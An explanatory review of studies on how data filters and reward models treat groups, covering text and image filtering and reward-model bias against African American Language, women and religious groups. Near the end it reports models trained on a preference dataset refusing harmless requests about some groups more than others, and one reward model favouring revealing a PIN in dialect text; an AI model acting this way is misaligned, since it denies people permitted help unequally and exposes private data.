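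Deas and colleagues ran the broadest test of filters on AAL. They took 235,490 web texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans. They took both sets from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. They then scored all the texts with 16 filters, which fall into four types:

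- a language identifier
- a toxicity classifier
- classifiers and word-sequence models that compare a text with reference texts such as Wikipedia, books or popular web pages, including the DataComp-LM filter
- filters that use a large language model's ratings, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier

Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave the AAL texts lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text. This is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL, and it shows that a filter's reference text isn't enough to predict which groups' writing will score lower.

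The study compares average scores and doesn't give pass rates, so the count of 13 can't be used to work out how much text each filter would remove. With this many texts, a gap of a hundredth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. If scores follow a normal curve and a filter keeps the top 10%, a gap that small would mean that the lower-scoring group's texts pass 98% as often as the higher-scoring group's.

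Documents labelled as AAL made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so the last two figures imply that a document labelled as AAL was about 30 times less likely than the average document to pass the educational filter.

However, many of the documents with that label are probably not AAL. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier picked out. They found identifiable AAL features in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier was trained on tweets, which may explain why it did badly on web pages.

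This weakens the results on web text considerably. A quality filter is supposed to remove lists of search terms, and some of the gap between "AAL" and "WME" may come from such spam. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter on average, and the school newspaper study found that shorter articles score lower. The C4 and FineWeb-Edu ratios rely on the same classifier, so the same doubt applies to them.

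A second experiment avoided the labelling problem by using known sources of AAL: interview transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the interviews, which are the closest to everyday speech, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. However, such transcripts are rare online, and the experiment had no matching WME interviews or lyrics. Comparing the same kind of text in both varieties would give much stronger evidence than either experiment.

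Keeping more pages labelled AAL wouldn't necessarily represent AAL speakers better. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts that contained AAL features were probably not written by native speakers. In some of these texts, companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the C4 pages labelled AAL shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how most speakers talk.

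### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied text *about* people. They surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies that developers use to keep harmful material out of training data, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to relying only on trusted sources. Reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none of these. They found few attempts to limit the side effects of filtering on minorities, and named as one notable exception the developers of the Dolma collection, who tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

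The researchers drew five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to pick out people's names and match them to Wikipedia titles. They then looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, which they had built mainly from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. They sorted the people into Western and "post-colonial" groups, and counted minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, in the second group. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions, and 79% of them were of men.

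The researchers tested seven filters. Two were word lists: the blocklist from C4 and a list of hate-speech terms from the HateBase database. Three were toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective, a free program called profanity-check, and the classifier from Dolma. The researchers built the other two, which were quality classifiers modelled on GPT-3's. One used Wikipedia as its examples of good text, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

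| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
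| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

When we compare women and men of the same origin, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate in every case but one. Perspective removed 0.11% of mentions of both post-colonial men and post-colonial women, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that these filters always remove women at a higher rate. Perspective's gap between Western women and Western men was only four or five mentions per sample, whereas profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men.

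The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions. Based on the removal rates in the table, the C4 blocklist alone would lower that share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter alone would raise it to 24.7%, despite removing a third of the mentions of women.

The researchers don't explain why the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Differences in topic are one possible reason, given the results in *AboutMe*. The filters showed no consistent pattern by origin. For example, the Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men, but the OpenWebText filter did the reverse.

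The experiment probably understates how much the blocklist removes in practice. The researchers removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's builders removed the whole page. That may be why the blocklist removed only 2% to 4% of mentions in the experiment but 21% of the text in C4.

These figures also cover only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and they don't show whether filters remove more writing *by* women. *AboutMe* didn't study gender, because few authors state it, but one of its results offers a hint. Dropping the 10% of pages that scored lowest for resemblance to Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of those by people who used "mommy". A similar filter could therefore raise women's share of the people a collection mentions while removing more of what some women write.

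### Intended removals and unfair losses

Some of these removals are deliberate. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl text even after filtering, and a developer may have good reasons to remove more of it. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing particular kinds of harm isn't necessarily bad. They found that the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers had removed was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered samples. The men's most common occupations hardly changed.

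Pornography could explain much of the gap between women and men. The C4 blocklist removed about 930 mentions of Western women per sample, and would have removed about 510 if it had filtered them at the same rate as mentions of Western men. If the extra 420 were all in pornographic text, the developer could defend the whole gap as intended, but the study doesn't report how many were. An actor's occupation doesn't show whether the text mentioning her is pornographic, because it may come from an advertisement for a video or from a news report about her lawsuit.

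Separating the two kinds of loss requires reading a sample of what the filter removed and checking it against the filter's stated purpose. Some removals would clearly fail this check. One of the five most frequently matched HateBase terms was "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies. The most common matches for the C4 blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name, and "sex", which appears in medical advice and in articles about discrimination. English pages that a language filter mistook for another language would also fail.

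After that check, the useful comparison is between the groups' false positive rates. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless text about men and 3% of harmless text about women, the difference is unfair even if most of what it removes is pornography. None of these studies reports false positive rates by group, so they can't show how much of each gap is unfair.

Such an audit depends on an agreed definition of harm, which is hard to get. Deas and colleagues asked three annotators whether texts containing AAL features reinforced stereotypes, and their answers agreed no more often than chance would predict. The annotators agreed only slightly more on whether a text was appropriate for a language model to write. Toxicity classifiers also disagree. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who says that a removal was intended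 therefore has to specify the filter's definition of harm and who chose it.

The defence that filtering removes harmful text doesn't work for quality filters, because they are bad at removing it. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, two quality filters were more likely to keep sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged than sentences in general. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones (90.5% in the paper's table, 93.5% in its text). A developer who uses such a filter therefore has to justify its losses by showing that the removed text was less useful for training. That would be hard to assume of a rural school's newspaper, because the GPT-3 filter's scores had little to do with accuracy or good writing.

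Comparing pages on the same topic would also help explain a gap between two groups. If the gap disappears within each topic, the filter isn't responding to the groups' language, and the developer could fix the gap by changing the mix of topics. If it persists, as it did for Asian pages with the language filters, something else about the pages is lowering their scores.

Finally, *AboutMe* points out that some people may prefer to keep their writing out of training data, because of copyright or because nobody asked for their consent. The filters in these studies don't use information about writers' wishes, so they remove some pages whose writers would have agreed to their use and keep others whose writers would have refused.

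## Who is removed when image training data are filtered?

Filtering images by CLIP score removes those whose captions mention LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate than those whose captions mention other groups, and images from non-Western websites at a higher rate than images from Western ones. Filtering by LAION's aesthetic predictor favours images whose captions mention women, and realistic paintings and photographs over sculpture or abstract art. Most of this evidence comes from one audit of each filter. Neither scoring model is a reward model in the strict sense.

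### Working out who is in the data

Image collections rarely record who appears in a picture, so Hong and colleagues had to infer it. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, applied its CLIP filter, and compared the 30% it kept with the rest. They had three sources of information about groups:

- **Captions:** They searched for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman". They set aside "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes.
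- **Faces:** They ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The software also guessed the person's gender and age. For race, they used CLIP to compare each face with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race.
- **Languages and web addresses:** They identified each caption's language with software, and each website's country from its domain name or the location of its server.

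All of these methods make mistakes. The race method was right for 91% of the test photographs but only 65% of those of Latina women. The test photographs came from the same database as the reference faces, so the method is probably less accurate on ordinary web pictures.

### What the CLIP filter removed

The filter removed captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words. C4's blocklist had a similar effect on text, but CLIP has no list of banned words and OpenAI didn't train it to detect offensive language. One possible explanation, which the audit didn't test, is that CLIP compares a caption with what is visible in the picture. The caption "Lesbian novelist at a book fair" may be accurate but match its picture poorly, because the picture doesn't show the novelist's sexuality.

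The filter kept 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", compared with 48% of all English captions. But among pictures with a single face, it kept about 25% of those that the software labelled female and 29% of those it labelled male, a pass-rate ratio of 0.87. These results are compatible because a caption that contains "woman" usually describes someone in the picture, which should raise its CLIP score, while a picture that shows a woman may have a caption about something else, such as the price of her coat.

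Among people under 20, pictures of girls passed the filter more often than pictures of boys. Above that age the pattern reversed, and pictures of older women passed substantially less often than pictures of older men.

Language had a large effect, as one would expect of a model that OpenAI trained on English captions. English made up 36% of the captions in a sample of 100,000. Since the filter kept 48% of English captions and 30% of captions overall, it must have kept only about 20% of those in other languages. English captions would then make up about 57% of the filtered data. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates after English.

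The filter also kept fewer pairs from non-Western country domains and from news sites outside the United States and Britain. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, these gaps shrank, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Much of the regional difference therefore comes from language.

A training experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that the filter loses some cultural information even when every caption is in English. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on five billion English image-caption pairs that passed a CLIP filter and another on five billion random English pairs. They then gave each model ten examples from each world region and tested whether it could identify where other photographs came from. The model trained on filtered data was wrong 64% of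 the time, and the model trained on random data was wrong 56% of the time. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the filtered data gave a slightly lower error rate (23.9% versus 24.3%), so a developer who checked only ImageNet would miss the loss.

In a test on everyday objects from six regions, the model trained on filtered data made more errors in all six, including Europe, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter mainly hurts non-Western regions.

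### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group that is already rare in the unfiltered data also passes the filter at a lower rate. In the sample of faces, the share of pictures labelled female, among those labelled male or female, fell from 41% before filtering to 38% after.

The evidence is strongest for languages. Among those with at least 100 captions in the sample, rarer languages tended to have lower pass rates, and the trend was statistically significant.

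Race doesn't fit the pattern. The researchers' method placed 67% of the faces in the White group, yet that group had the second-lowest pass rate, above only the Asian group. The Black group had the highest. Exclusion amplification is therefore a tendency that doesn't affect every rare group, so an auditor has to check for it in each attribute.

One explanation is that CLIP gives high scores to pictures like those most common in its training data. If so, the filter would tend to reproduce the make-up of those data. OpenAI never released them, so nobody outside the company can check this directly. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) provides some indirect support. It found that the synthetic images with the highest CLIP scores were closer to typical examples of their category than to unusual ones. That test used simple categories of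 objects and animals, so the result may not hold for pictures of people.

The audit also can't separate the filter's response to a group from differences in captions between websites. If captions on one country's websites tend to describe the pictures carefully and those on another's tend to repeat the shop's name, a filter with no cultural bias would still keep more images from the first country.

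### Sexual material that survived

DataComp's builders had used other classifiers to remove sexual material before the CLIP filter ran. Hong and colleagues checked what those classifiers had missed by using a Cloudflare service that sorts websites by subject. Of about 400,000 image-text pairs, 4,104 came from websites in categories such as pornography and violence. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, which is not much less than its overall rate of 30%.

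The researchers then read the captions from those websites and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which passed the CLIP filter. At that rate, filtering the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would leave roughly 350,000 explicit captions. The paper gives a range of 250,000 to 450,000, but with only 11 captions to go on, sampling error alone allows a range of about 180,000 to 630,000. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers read only English captions from websites that Cloudflare had flagged, and they didn't look at the pictures.

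Some of the LGBTQ+ captions that the CLIP filter removed may have been pornographic, which makes the result for LGBTQ+ people harder to interpret. The filter kept only 5% of the explicit captions, and "lesbian" is common in the titles of pornography.

### Which captions reach a high aesthetic score

Taylor and colleagues studied filtering with LAION's aesthetic predictor. They compared the captions in the loosest LAION-Aesthetics subset, which has a minimum score of 4.5, with those in the strictest, which has a minimum of 6.5. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a given word is:

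PMI = log(share of captions containing the word at 6.5 and above / share of captions containing the word in the whole set)

A PMI of 0 means that the word is equally common in both sets. A positive value means that it is more common among the high-scoring images, and a negative value means that it is less common. PMI is also the logarithm of a ratio, the pass rate of images whose captions contain the word divided by the average pass rate. With natural logarithms, a PMI of −0.95 means that images whose captions contain the word reach a score of 6.5 at 39% of the average rate.

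"Woman" had the highest PMI of all the identity words in the study. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely than average to reach a score of 6.5, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely. The CLIP filter, by contrast, passed women's faces at a lower rate.

PMI doesn't show how many pictures are involved. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, but their counts were very different.

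| Word in the caption | Images that scored at least 6.5 |
|---|---|
| Woman or women | 15,706 |
| White | 9,617 |
| Gay | 102 |
| Latino, Latina or Latinx | 26 |
| Lesbian | 20 |
| Transgender | 9 |
| Bisexual | 2 |
| Non-binary | 0 |

The zero for "non-binary" doesn't prove that the predictor scores such pictures low. Only about one image in 1,900 reaches 6.5, so if the larger set had 1,900 captions with that word, we would expect only one of those images to reach that score. A count of zero would be surprising only if there had been almost 6,000 such captions. Whatever the reason, a developer who trains on the high-scoring subset gets no pictures with that word in the caption.

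Captions also leave out what their writers take for granted, and as Taylor and colleagues point out, many don't mention that a person is white. A writer may caption one picture "an Asian woman" and another just "a woman", so the captions that say "Caucasian" are a small and unusual sample of the pictures that show white people. The word "white" is even less informative, since it may describe a wall or a wedding dress. Images whose captions mentioned Asian people were more likely to score at least 6.5 than those whose captions mentioned Caucasians or Europeans, but because of these omissions, the difference doesn't show that the predictor prefers pictures of Asian people.

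### A test on museum pieces

To compare cultures without relying on captions, Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, and none of those came from the departments that hold African, Islamic or Egyptian art. They conclude that the predictor judges art by white, Western tastes, which they call an "imperial gaze".

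The museum's other departments make this conclusion less secure.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
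| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

No picture from Medieval Art, the Cloisters (which also holds medieval European art) or Greek and Roman Art scored 6.5 or above, and Greek and Roman Art had the lowest median of any department. The department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania had almost the same median as European sculpture and decorative arts. If its works had reached 6.5 at the same rate, we would expect 0.16 of a picture to pass, so its count of zero is no evidence that the predictor treats African objects worse than European ones.

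The predictor tends to score flat pictures higher, which explains much of the result. Of the 177 high-scoring works, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the works. The museum's African, Egyptian and Greek collections consist largely of objects, so the effects of medium and culture are hard to separate.

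More realistic art also tended to score higher. The researchers scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. About 12% of the cityscapes reached 6.5, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 reached that score, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. These differences arose mostly within Western art, so a general preference for Western culture can't explain them.

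However, *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) shows the predictor giving disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots, so realism doesn't fully describe what it favours. That comparison used only a handful of pictures and came from developers presenting their own aesthetic scorer.

A preference for one medium can still exclude a culture's art. If a developer keeps only images that score at least 6.5, the generator will learn nothing from the museum's African collection, whether the predictor gives low scores to African art or to three-dimensional objects. A separate threshold for pictures of objects could help if the cause is the medium, but if the cause is culture, African masks would still be removed more often than European statues. The best test of the cause would compare similar works, such as portraits painted in Iran and in Italy, or sculptures from several continents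 photographed in the same way.

### Whose ratings trained the predictor

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the aesthetic predictor alone. Taylor and colleagues traced its training data through public code, documentation and an unlisted video linked in LAION's online chat. The data came from three sets of pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10.

| Dataset | Pictures | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
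|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372, all AI-generated | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

At most 312 people rated about 40% of the pictures, and most of those pictures got their "aesthetic score" from one person. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in the Simulacra set. Its documentation warns that the raters were probably mostly Americans and Europeans with a taste for fantasy and "nerdy" images, although nobody surveyed them. Schuhmann chose the type of model by looking at its results, and gave the datasets equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste".

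The ratings also measured different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph fitted a theme, while the AI enthusiasts rated each picture on its own. Contests on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to produce lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to score frightening pictures as if they were ugly. It was also trained only on each picture's average rating, which hides how much people disagreed. In the contest dataset, people disagreed most about unconventional photographs.

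This history fits the predictor's preferences, since about 60% of the training pictures were photographs, but it doesn't prove that the raters' backgrounds caused those preferences. To test that, someone would have to train the same model on other people's ratings and see whether its scores changed.

### Filters in use now

Some developers have moved from CLIP and LAION's aesthetic predictor to newer scoring models, which the two audits didn't cover. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) removes pictures scored below 60 by the aesthetic scorer ArtiMuse or below 4.0 by the quality scorer DeQA-Score. The company behind *WeLM-Image* trained its own aesthetic scorer using a method for learning from pairwise preferences. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses a model similar to CLIP to measure how closely each picture matches phrases such as "a professional photograph with great composition", which explicitly builds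 a preference for professional photography into the filter.

LAION's predictor is also still in use. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 104 million images for training image generators. For its two largest sources, the team dropped every image that scored below 5.0 on the predictor or was smaller than 512 by 512 pixels. Together these rules kept about 91 million of 2.8 billion images, or 3%.

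Aubin and colleagues then had a vision-language model label about five million of the images remaining in MONET. European and North American settings dominated, and both light and dark skin tones were underrepresented compared with medium ones. Men and women were roughly balanced. Aubin and colleagues attribute the imbalances largely to the sources. But they labelled only the finished collection, so they can't tell how much of the imbalance was in the sources and how much their filters added. Labelling a sample of the removed images as well would answer that question.

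Developers who balance their data don't necessarily balance it by demographic group. *Sapiens2* (2026) describes filtering four billion web images down to one billion pictures of people, partly by aesthetic and realism scores. The developers balanced the result by pose, viewpoint, clothing, scene and lighting, a list that doesn't include age, gender or skin tone.

Leaving out a quality filter doesn't restore images that earlier filters removed. MOSS-Image was trained on flawed pictures, with captions that described faults such as watermarks and blurry faces so that the model would learn to recognise them as faults. However, one of its sources was ReLAION, a revised version of LAION-5B, which had already been filtered with CLIP.

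### When inclusion does harm

A higher pass rate doesn't always benefit a group. Taylor and colleagues warn that adding pictures of women to training data could make image generators better at producing fake sexual images of women without their consent. They didn't test whether aesthetic filtering makes a generator more likely to produce such images, and they call for research on it. They also think women's high PMI may itself be harmful, because it reflects a long tradition of art made to please male viewers.

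Hong and colleagues found that captions combining "Asian" or "Latina" with a word for women passed the CLIP filter more often than captions combining "Asian" or "Latino" with a word for men. They connect this to sexualised stereotypes of these women in American media. The finding is tentative because some of the combinations in their analysis had as few as ten captions.

Filtering also creates a problem for artists whose pictures it keeps. About 52% of the pictures that score at least 6.5 come from 25 web domains, and many of these sites are places where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. Because their pictures score highly, developers use more of them, usually without asking, to train systems that compete with the artists for jobs. For these reasons, Taylor and colleagues would prefer developers to measure specific properties, such as photorealism, and say which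 ones their models favour, rather than seek a fairer universal score for beauty.

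## Do the reward models that rank chatbot answers penalise some groups' language or views?

Reward models for chatbots give lower scores to answers that software has translated into African American Language (AAL), but tests on text written by people show no consistent penalty. Reward models' scores also match the judgements of some groups of users more closely than others, and the differences are clearer for religion, ethnicity and location than for gender. Most of the models in these studies are reward models in the strict sense, but a few are chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can convert these chatbots' word probabilities into reward scores.

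### Answers in African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers from White Mainstream English into African American Language (AAL), then counted how often each model gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 did worse on the AAL versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but in the AAL version it preferred the answer "1234".

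The researchers also compared each model's scores for the same answer in the two varieties. They report Cohen's d, the average gap measured in standard deviations, where a positive value means the model preferred WME. On the machine-translated answers, d was positive for every model and ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, a moderate to large effect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34, with six models preferring WME, nine preferring AAL, and two showing no significant preference.

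Errors in the translations could explain part of this difference. The software applies ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules, and the pronunciation rules respell "the" as "deh" and "remember" as "rememba". A reward model that penalises misspellings would therefore seem biased against AAL. In earlier studies, AAL speakers accepted the results of each grammar rule at least 91% of the time, and rated text with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the translations. It gave the better answers an average AAL probability of 10%, up from 6% before translation, while the AAL texts written by people averaged 39%.

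The human-written pairs have a different weakness. Most are tweets and none have prompts, whereas reward models learn to score chatbot answers. The three strongest preferences for AAL also came from DPO chatbots, not dedicated reward models. Of the 12 dedicated models, five preferred WME, five preferred AAL and two preferred neither. The large penalty in the first test may therefore be partly a penalty for odd spelling. Chatbot answers that AAL speakers had written in both varieties would be a much better test.

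Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers in the user's variety of English. When the prompt was in AAL, every model scored WME answers higher, with an average d of 0.57. When the prompt was in WME, the average was 0.62. The user's dialect made almost no difference, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL in WME. This result depends on the same translations. Some AAL speakers may also prefer answers in WME. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

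### When only the user changes

Other researchers have kept the answer fixed and changed the prompt. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared standard English and AAL versions of 1,200 reasoning prompts. The AAL penalty varied with the task and the reward model. When the researchers scored single words as complete answers, words found only in the AAL texts scored higher than words found only in the standard English ones. The penalties therefore can't be explained by generally lower scores for AAL vocabulary.

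*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a similar test for race and gender. A recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man.

Such a bonus does not by itself change which answer the user gets. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The same is true of reinforcement learning methods that grade each answer against others to the same prompt. The bonus would matter if a developer set one minimum score for answers to many different prompts, because more of the answers to prompts about white people or men would pass.

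The study also found that the reward model gives higher scores to answers tailored to the person in the prompt. This difference in scores does affect comparisons between answers, so training would teach the chatbot to answer different groups differently.

### Whose judgments reward models predict best

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world described themselves and rated chatbots' answers. The researchers used the ratings to form pairs of answers and measured how often each model ranked a pair the same way as the person who had rated them. They then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

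| Attribute | Gap between highest and lowest group, in percentage points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

A large gap between the highest and lowest groups can arise by chance when there are many small groups. One model's gap of 10.1 points for religion, for example, was not statistically significant. The tests may also overstate significance, because they treat each user's many comparisons as independent. PRISM users also chose their own questions, so a group could have lower agreement because it asked about subjects where answers are harder to rank.

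Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's answers. The models' results were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

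The models tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education groups, so the result for education is less certain.

A close match doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model favours a group's views. If a model gives every option a similar score, the percentages will be nearly equal, which will resemble the answers of whichever group is most divided. Telling the models which group to represent barely changed the results, and most models matched a group better without such a prompt. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may differ.

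### A benchmark whose groups are academic fields

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports unfairness between groups in all eight reward models tested. The groups were eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, which the researchers treated as occupational groups. They took 2,000 papers from each field and had the reward models score each paper's real abstract as the answer to a prompt asking for an abstract to match its title. They assumed all the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them, so a fair model should give each field the same average score.

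An analysis of variance first compared the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. The resulting statistic, F, is about 1 when the group makes no difference, and it ranged from 70 to 518. Tukey's test then compared every pair of groups, allowing for the number of comparisons. In each model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

These counts are a poor guide to the size of the differences, because with 2,000 texts per group, Tukey's test can detect a gap as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation. The F values imply that the field explained between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores.

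Texts from different groups were also always on different subjects. Economics and mathematics abstracts differ in vocabulary, notation and probably length, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the author's occupation. It shows that reward models score subjects differently, but doesn't show that they penalise economists. Abstracts from different fields would also never compete as answers to the same prompt.

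Song and colleagues' fairness measure can't support their conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest. They divided the largest gap between groups by the model's average score. Only differences between reward scores have meaning, so the average is arbitrary, and so is the ratio. NVIDIA's Nemotron model looked like one of the fairest on this measure, yet it had the second-highest F-statistic, which compares the variation in scores between groups with the variation within them.

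### Stereotypes about groups

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, studied text about groups using 2,123 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair continue the same short context, but one matches a stereotype and the other contradicts it. For example, "He is a pacifist" contradicts the stereotype when it follows "He is an Arab from the Middle East".

Skywork-8B, one of the five reward models studied in detail, chose the stereotype 51% of the time overall because opposite biases nearly cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but in only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. In a wider set of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite, and the results for occupations were the same. For race, seven preferred stereotypes and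 seven preferred the opposite.

A second gender test, using sentences that were identical except for a pronoun such as "he" or "she", gave different results. Skywork-8B preferred the male version 73% of the time, while two of the other four models preferred the female version. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between pronouns but the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes, so the pronoun test alone would not have revealed its bias.

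Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. But this preference disappeared when the researchers told the model to score continuations, so it may not appear in ordinary use.

### Annotators and the examples they label

One proposed cause of these biases is that annotators don't represent the people who use chatbots. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion may arise because companies hire annotators mainly in regions with good English and low wages. Developers seldom publish who their annotators were, and the study has no data on them.

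The choice of annotators could affect a reward model's scores, because people from different groups may want different things from a chatbot. PRISM participants' stated preferences differed by group, with Black participants, for example, rating creativity and personalisation higher. This evidence is indirect, and showing an effect on scores would require training the same model on labels from different groups.

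The texts that annotators see may matter as much as who the annotators are. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public datasets behind 13 of their 17 models. The average AAL probability was 5% to 8%, which suggests that AAL is rare in these data. This could explain the models' lower accuracy on AAL, although Mire and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on more AAL.

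*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. In one part, annotators asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and identified the more harmful one. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the second part.

The researchers read about 4,200 conversations from that part, all of which annotators had chosen as less harmful than the alternative. Only 12% contained a proper refusal or a helpful explanation. In 44%, the chatbot failed to answer usefully, for example by writing nonsense. The other 44% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. A model trained on these data could learn to associate "Muslim" with dangerous requests and to favour useless answers to such requests. Hiring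 a more representative group of annotators wouldn't prevent this if they had to choose between the same bad answers.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models, which had no extensive safety training, on versions of the dataset. They found that this training could make the models refuse harmless requests about some groups more often than about others. They used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, so the result links the preference data directly to the finished model's behaviour.

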